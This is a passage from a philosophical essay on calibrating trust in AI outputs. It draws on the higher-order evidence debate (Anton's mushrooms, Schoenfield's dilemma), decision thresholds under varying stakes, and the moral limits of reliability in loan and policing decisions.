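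| Different questions | Holding back is sensible; the process is good enough | Acting is sensible; the process is not good enough |

The last view is the most convincing. It gives a person advice she can follow, and it explains why objective reliability still matters, since her evidence is about objective reliability and it determines how many people get hurt. It also helps investigators work out after an accident whether someone has to repair a bad process or improve tests that gave misleading evidence.

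When the commander decides, she can use only the answer based on what she knows, so separating the two answers does not avoid the question of what she ought to do. Someone who knew the 97 per cent figure, such as a developer with records from other police forces, ought to tell her, and her answer would then change.

### Evidence about one's own thinking

The advice to the commander depends on the idea that confidence should match expected reliability. Philosophers have mostly debated this idea as it applies to people's own reasoning, under the heading of higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) defines this as evidence that bears on a believer's rational capacities, epistemic performance or evidential situation.

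Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, describe Anton, an anaesthetist who concludes from complicated medical evidence that dose B is right for his patient. He has reasoned correctly. The hospital's chef then confesses that he put reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's food, and says that doctors under their influence choose the right dose only 60 per cent of the time. In fact the mushrooms were ordinary porcini, but neither man has any reason to suspect this.

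Anton would be reasoning badly if he replied that dose B is right, that he chose it, and that the mushrooms therefore can't have affected him. He would be relying on the reasoning that the chef has called into question. Many philosophers in the debate therefore add an independence requirement, under which people must set their reasoning aside when they estimate how reliable it is.

The simplest proposal is that Anton should now be 60 per cent confident in dose B. In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, White (2009) asks whether people should treat their own opinions like instrument readings. Sliwa and Horowitz say he suggests, but does not defend, the rule that a person's confidence in a conclusion should equal the reliability they expected before drawing it.

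Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, adds that a single reliability figure may not be enough. Suppose a forecaster who is planning a picnic for tomorrow is 60 per cent confident that it will rain. She then learns that wishful thinking often distorts her forecasts. She should become more confident of rain, because her hope for a dry day has probably lowered her estimate. Christensen therefore asks how confident she would be if she set her reasoning aside but took into account that she had reached 60 per cent under these conditions. He calls this the Simple Thermometer Model, and thinks it has difficulties too.

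Sliwa and Horowitz object that White's rule leaves out the medical evidence. Anton's colleague Anna looks at the same evidence, wrongly concludes that dose A is right, and hears the same story about mushrooms. Under the rule, her 60 per cent confidence in A is just as rational as Anton's in B. Sliwa and Horowitz propose instead that people should have this degree of confidence in whatever the evidence actually favours, so both doctors should be 60 per cent confident in B.

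This has an odd consequence, which Sliwa and Horowitz accept. Anton thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the evidence favours B. If it does, he should be 60 per cent confident in B, and if it favours A, he should be only 40 per cent confident in B. On average, the confidence he thinks he should have is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent, but the rule requires 60. He can therefore think his confidence may be too high, but not that it may be too low.

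### Confidence in which conclusion?

Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, argues that both rules fail. She uses "calibrationism" for the general view that confidence should match expected reliability. Under White's rule, people should have that confidence in their own conclusions, which makes being rational too easy. Suppose someone with an excellent record of simple reasoning about coins sees a coin land heads 100 times and concludes that the next toss will be tails. Her record gives her a high expected reliability, so the rule counts her confidence in tails as rational.

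Sliwa and Horowitz's rule, that people should instead have that confidence in whatever the evidence favours, gives the wrong result in other cases. Schoenfield imagines someone who concludes from meteorological evidence that tomorrow will be sunny. An oracle tells her that the evidence supports rain, and that her conclusions from such evidence are nearly always wrong. Her expected reliability is now close to zero, so under the rule she should have almost no confidence in rain, even though she knows that the evidence supports it.

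Sliwa and Horowitz mention an argument by Egan and Elga that people cannot rationally regard themselves as worse than chance. Schoenfield thinks this may be true of people's settled beliefs, but not of the conclusions they would draw from the evidence before correcting for their own faults. People can learn without paradox that those uncorrected conclusions are usually wrong.

She also argues that Sliwa and Horowitz's rule is poorly motivated. If a thermometer is right half the time and reads 53 degrees, we should be 50 per cent confident that it is 53 degrees, not 50 per cent confident in whatever the temperature actually is. The rule is also hard to follow, since Anton would have to work out which dose the evidence favours, and he has reason to think he does that badly.

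Schoenfield's tentative solution is to treat calibration as a principle of reasoning. People use such a principle to move from one thought to the next, so it suits someone who is deliberating. A theory of rational belief is instead used to evaluate how well a person's beliefs fit her total evidence, which interests an observer more. On this view, Anna could reason well after hearing about the mushrooms and still have a belief that her evidence doesn't support.

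This resembles the view that objective reliability and grounds are relevant to different questions, although both of Schoenfield's standards concern what people do with evidence. It seems the best response to her dilemma, but she admits it is only a sketch and leaves much to explain about how the two standards interact.

### Weatherson and Lasonen-Aarnio

Brian Weatherson rejects the assumption that evidence about one's thinking must change one's original belief. Sliwa and Horowitz quote him as holding that someone in a position like Anton's should keep her belief and also believe that she has most reason not to hold it. Defenders of such views point out that the patient's weight and age are evidence about the dose, while the chef's confession is evidence about Anton.

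Sliwa and Horowitz reply that this would let Anton bootstrap. Suppose he works out 20 more doses while believing that he is only 60 per cent reliable. If he remains confident in every answer, he can conclude that he got all 20 right. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of doing that, so he could infer that the mushrooms had no effect without checking any of the doses. If he is only 60 per cent confident in each answer, he can't conclude that he got all 20 right.

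According to Schoenfield, Weatherson also thinks that calibrationists assume "judgments screen evidence". This means that once a person has drawn a conclusion, the original evidence makes no further difference to how confident she should be:

P(claim | conclusion) = P(claim | conclusion and evidence)

Sliwa and Horowitz can deny this, since on their rule the evidence still determines which dose Anton should favour. But the rule gives the evidence a strangely limited role, because Anton should end up 0.6 confident in B whether the evidence supported B to degree 0.7 or 0.99 before the chef arrived. They doubt that the strength of the evidence should always matter, because even a mathematical proof, which supports its conclusion as strongly as possible, should convince someone less if she learns that she was drugged when she checked it.

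Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that if evidence of flawed thinking can defeat a belief, a theory of justification needs two tiers. Roughly, people should believe what their evidence supports, and they should also give up beliefs they have reason to think came from a flawed process. Anton cannot meet both requirements. One could add a rule about which requirement takes priority, but Anton might then get evidence that he had misapplied that rule too.

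In *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas*, Skipper defends higher-order defeat against the threat of epistemic dilemmas, in which nothing a person could believe would be rational. Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, holds that some theories of defeat escape Lasonen-Aarnio's main argument, though two further problems she raises threaten them too. He criticises one of these problems for relying on an assumption that nobody could justify. Sliwa and Horowitz concede that there may be no right answer for someone who has reason to doubt all her reasoning at once.

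Accepting dilemmas has a drawback, which Schoenfield illustrates with a pilot who wants to fly to Hawaii. The pilot's evidence settles whether she has enough fuel, and she concludes that she does. Ground control then warns her that lack of oxygen makes pilots at her altitude only 60 per cent reliable at such calculations. Suppose she should lower her confidence to 60 per cent and turn back if she calculated correctly, but no belief would be rational if she made a mistake. On this theory, she should turn back only if she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii.

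### From one's own reasoning to an instrument

Most of these objections are weaker when someone relies on an AI system. An operator who can see only the label "door" has no separate evidence about the door for the label to screen off. She also doesn't face Schoenfield's dilemma, because the label is the only conclusion available to her. Her confidence in the label should match how reliable she expects such labels to be. Calibrationists borrowed this idea from instruments, and it works better for instruments than for people's own reasoning.

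A person judging an AI system's output should use the expected reliability for that particular output, not an average over all outputs. Sliwa and Horowitz report that White makes the same point about processes in general. In the screening programme, for example, a woman with a positive result should go by how often positive results are right, not by the system's overall accuracy.

The independence requirement also applies to instruments, as Roxanne's fuel gauge illustrates. Sliwa and Horowitz let people treat their own reasoning as reliable until they have evidence against it, because they think scepticism would otherwise follow. This default trust should not extend to AI systems, because people can do without a particular chatbot and can use their other sources to test it. So a lack of complaints about a new system is not a good enough reason to rely on it.

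The case is harder when the user has an opinion of her own. Suppose a doctor is right about 80 per cent of scans and an AI system about 90 per cent, their errors are independent, and illness and health are equally likely. If they disagree about a scan, either the system is right and the doctor wrong, or the reverse, so the probability that the system is right is:

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18/0.26 ≈ 69%

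The doctor should lean towards the system's answer, but with much less than 90 per cent confidence. She has to treat her own opinion as a second instrument, which raises the puzzles about one's own reasoning again. She may even have seen something on the scan that clearly settles the matter, which an average of 80 per cent does not reflect. But to rely on that impression, she needs grounds for thinking that she is usually right when a case seems this clear to her.

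Even the commander can't avoid these puzzles entirely, because she reached 91.6 per cent by reasoning. If she learns that she did the calculation after two nights without sleep, she has higher-order evidence about her estimate of the map and is in much the same position as Anton. She can at least ask someone else to repeat the calculation.

### Whether higher stakes raise the standard

The decision rule gives the vague word "reliable" a precise cut-off for each use, depending on the stakes. Some philosophers think the stakes also affect whether a belief is justified or counts as knowledge, an idea called pragmatic encroachment.

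Schmidt and Blatt explain it with a well-known example. Someone plans to deposit a cheque on a Friday but sees long queues at the bank. He remembers that the bank is open on Saturdays, so he decides to come back the next day. If he risks only a small fine, we might say he knows the bank will be open. But if missing the deposit would be disastrous, we might say he doesn't know and should check, even though his memory is just as good in both cases.

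Schmidt and Blatt apply this to AI in two ways. When more is at stake, a process must yield a higher share of true beliefs to count as reliable, and the person relying on it needs a more thorough justification for thinking it is reliable. They acknowledge that philosophers dispute pragmatic encroachment. Its opponents, called purists, hold that the stakes affect only what people should do.

The decision rule supports the purists. Suppose the man's memory makes it 97 per cent probable that the bank will be open, and avoiding the queue is worth one unit to him. If he would lose four units should the bank be closed, his threshold is 80 per cent and he should go home. If he would lose 999 units, the threshold is 99.9 per cent and he should queue, even though the probability is still 97 per cent.

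Purists can also explain why people should gather more evidence when more is at stake. If the commander lost one unit from a mistake instead of 19, her threshold for acting would be 50 per cent. She would then do best to act even if there were a serious mismatch, because the officer would still be right 60 per cent of the time. Learning whether there was a mismatch wouldn't change her decision, so it would be worth nothing to her. When she stands to lose 19 units, it is worth up to 0.72 units per incident.

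This explains the behaviour in the bank cases, but perhaps not the way people talk about them. With so much at stake, it would sound strange for the man to say "I know it will be open, but I had better check." Schmidt and Blatt's view accounts for this more easily. For AI systems, though, keeping reliability and stakes separate has a practical advantage. If a certifier reports how often beliefs based on a system are true, people with different amounts at stake can each apply their own threshold. If the certifier reports only that the system is reliable, they also need to know what stakes the certifier had in mind.

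A certifier may still have to approve or reject a system for a particular use, and the stakes then matter in the way Schmidt and Blatt describe. They also point out that one threshold may not be enough, because some errors can matter more than others. If acting on a wrong "clear" does 19 units of harm and acting on a right one does one unit of good, the commander needs a 95 per cent probability that the "clear" is right. But if evacuating a building prevents 19 units of harm when there is radiation and does one unit of harm when there is none, she should evacuate if the probability of radiation is above 5 per cent.

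### When reliability is not enough

The decision rule adds up benefits and harms regardless of who they affect. Suppose a bank's system judges 1,000 loan applications and gets 980 right. It is wrong about nine of the 900 applicants from a majority group, or 1 per cent, and 11 of the 100 from a minority, or 11 per cent. If the bank needs a reliability of 95 per cent, the system meets that standard overall, at 98 per cent, but not for the minority, at 89 per cent. Schmidt and Blatt say that high-stakes uses may require separate standards for different social groups.

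Reporting results by group would reveal this problem. But a refused applicant may have a moral complaint even if the system is equally accurate for everyone. She may have a right to hear the reasons, correct a mistake in her records, or have a responsible person reconsider the decision, and a high success rate doesn't give her any of these.

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people who adopt machine learning usually act as reliabilists without saying so, accepting its outputs because it has worked. The paper holds that in some high-stakes areas this leaves out moral justification, which requires robust human processes as a "moral wrapper" around the outputs. It also suggests that standard demands to explain how an opaque model works inside may be misplaced.

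This is right about what reliability leaves out, and the moral requirement applies even if everyone knows how reliable the system is. A bank with perfect evidence that its system is right 98 per cent of the time would still owe something to the people it misjudges. The moral case can also be stronger for some uses of an output than for others. A police force might be entitled to treat a 98 per cent reliable match as a reason to look for more evidence, but not as its only reason to arrest someone.

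Human review does not automatically provide what is missing. If Lucie appeals against her credit score and an employee confirms it because the system is usually right, the bank has only relied on the system a second time. The appeal is useful to her only if the employee can consider evidence the system didn't have, such as proof that a debt in her file belongs to someone else, and has the authority to change the decision.
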